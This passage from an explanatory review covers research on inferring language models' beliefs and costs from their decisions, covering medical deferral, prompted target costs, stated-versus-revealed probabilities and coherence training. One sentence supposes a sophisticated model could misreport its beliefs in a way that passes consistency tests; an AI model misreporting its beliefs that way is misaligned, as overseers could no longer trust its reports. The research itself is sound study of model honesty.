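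The comparison slightly favours the fitted costs, since they were chosen to match these decisions. Also, in some settings the models deferred on almost every patient. A cost of deferring close to zero will reproduce that behaviour whatever the other two costs are, so a high score in those settings isn't evidence of carefully balanced preferences. But the stated costs matched the decisions so poorly, particularly for GPT-5 with minimal effort, that they can't be a good description of how the models decide.

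The fits also depend on the stated probabilities. Randomly changing them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%. A consistent bias would be more serious, because the observer would mistake it for a view about the costs, as with the doctor who overestimated the risk of a heart attack.

### What a prompt changes

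To test whether instructions can change a model's fitted costs, Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and then fitted the costs again. The cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek R1 did worst.

The fitted costs can also predict how much a prompt will help. For each set of target costs, Yamin and colleagues calculated how far the total loss would fall if the model decided rationally with its beliefs, its costs, or both replaced, and compared this with the actual fall. They did the same for prompts that gave each patient's true probability of illness.

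| Added to the prompt | Assumption behind the prediction | Correlation with the actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | Costs become the target, beliefs stay the same | 0.56 |
| Target costs | Costs become those fitted after the prompt, beliefs stay the same | 0.91 |
| True probability | Belief becomes the true probability, costs stay the same | −0.26 |
| True probability | Belief becomes the true probability, costs become those fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

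The two correlations for target costs suggest that the prompts worked mostly by changing the costs, as intended, and that predictions went wrong mainly because models adopted the target costs imperfectly. But the calculation behind the 0.91 uses decisions made after the prompt, so it isn't a forecast.

With true probabilities, however, the prediction using the old costs was worse than useless, while the one using the new costs did well. If the prompt had changed only the models' beliefs, the costs fitted afterwards would have been the same as before, and both predictions would have worked equally well. So the prompt, which was meant to change beliefs, also changed the fitted utility.

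The example with two thresholds shows how this can happen. Suppose the prompt states that the probability of illness is 0.4. With the old costs, in units of a false alarm, the model expects to lose 0.6 by diagnosing illness, 1.6 by ruling it out and 0.5 by deferring, so it should defer. If it diagnoses illness anyway, a better belief can't explain the choice, so the observer has to change the costs, for instance by raising the cost of deferring above 0.6. Yamin and colleagues found that, with a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if the cost of deferring had risen.

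It is less clear that the models' preferences really changed. The fitted costs also shifted when the prompt contained only the model's own earlier estimate, which adds no information about the patient. A model may defer partly because its estimate is uncertain, and a figure in the prompt may remove that uncertainty. The fit represents belief by a single probability, so this uncertainty can only show up in the fitted cost of deferring. If so, this is a version of the problem with ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn.

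### Testing stated beliefs without a utility function

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), tested whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decisions. It used the same models and domains, and the test didn't require knowing or fitting any costs.

One requirement is that the stated probability reflect everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. For example, a model might state a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is accurate on average, but the diagnosed patients are ill more often than the others, so the model must have used information that the stated probability left out.

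Another requirement is monotonicity, which means that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that such data can test. The choices could have come from an agent that holds the stated belief and roughly maximizes some expected utility if and only if both conditions hold.

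All 16 combinations of model and domain failed the first requirement, mostly by small amounts. Knowing the decision in addition to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On monotonicity, nine combinations passed clearly, six were consistent with a weaker form, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, violated it.

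A model can fail the test without misreporting its belief. Suppose its utility penalises missing an illness more when the patient is old, and old patients are ill more often. Its decisions will then carry information about who is ill beyond what its reported probabilities convey, even if those probabilities are honest. Yamin and colleagues handle this by adopting the convention that utility may depend only on the decision and the patient's true condition, and that anything else that tracks illness counts as belief. Some such restriction is needed, because a utility that could depend on every detail of the patient could explain any behaviour without beliefs. Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport in a way that satisfies both conditions.

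The models' probabilities also broke the rules of probability. If a model gives a probability of 20% for smokers, 10% for non-smokers and 50% that a patient smokes, it should give 15% for a patient whose smoking habits it doesn't know. The models' answers broke this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical model's predictions did. The models whose decisions agreed best with their stated beliefs were not always the ones that followed this rule most closely.

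### One belief behind sixteen answers

A stated probability is only one piece of evidence about a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 and infer it from many answers at once. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considers whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

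For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions. Three asked for the probability of the event, as a number, in words or as a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model set its own standard for acting. The other 12 specified when to act, in three ways that are equivalent for an agent that maximizes its expected payoff. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability is at least 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or to consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise.

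They assume that the chance of a yes to decision j depends on z through

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j · log(z / (1 − z)), with β_j > 0

where α_j and β_j are the same for every case. With β_j = 2 and α_j = 2.77, for instance, the model says yes 16% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.2 and 94% when it is 0.5. The numerical answers fix the scale, because on average they must equal z.

The monotonicity restriction is the condition that β_j is positive. It requires a higher z to make every yes more likely, so z has to act as a degree of confidence in the event. Without this restriction, the test would mean little, because a single number can encode any set of answers. For example, the digits of z = 0.0110100… could list a no (0) or a yes (1) for each decision in turn. A rule that read off these digits would reproduce every choice, but nobody could interpret such a number as a belief.

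To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder used each group of answers to infer z for new cases and then predict the other group. For the strongest models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate for a domain and a style of instruction not used in the fit.

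These results are reassuring about simply asking a model for its probability. For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. The stronger models also kept closer to the thresholds in their instructions. Weaker models applied different standards to equivalent questions, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. An observer who fitted a utility function to their bets alone would infer more caution than one who fitted it to their screening decisions.

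Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their numerical results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Like Dennett, they judge attributing beliefs to a model by how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

They also tested whether a model's belief stays the same across conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and collected five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This may help explain why stated beliefs failed the test in the last section. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model may have reached a different belief before it decided. Asking for both in one conversation would avoid this, but the stated probability could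 then influence the decision.

### Training models to act on their beliefs

Developers can also train a model to have the preferences or consistency that fitting is meant to measure. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, and report that its choices closely matched both targets.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, worked with six small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and asked for yes-or-no decisions with stated costs. A student might be at risk of dropping out, for example, where unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The right rule is to act when the probability is at least

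c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 100 / 1,100 = 0.091

so once a model has stated a probability, only one action is correct.

Before training, when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same answer. Adding payoffs to a case also changed the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence was the same. Ramsey's method of measuring belief assumes that payoffs don't change beliefs, so an observer who offered these models bets would partly be measuring the effect of the offer.

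Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own original probabilities and the actions they imply, which taught consistency rather than accuracy. When the training examples included the calculation step by step, three of the six models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions, as long as the problem was worded in a familiar way. The improved consistency carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. When the training examples left out an entire type of payoff, three of the models did worse on that type than they had before training if asked to reason step by step.

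Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some of the problems with irrelevant text. Without the missing cost, no action is correct. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models were right at least 93% of the time. These models name the missing cost and decline to decide, which is safer for a user. But decisions made without stated costs are the ones that reveal the costs a model itself assigns, so when a model declines, an observer has fewer choices from which to infer them.
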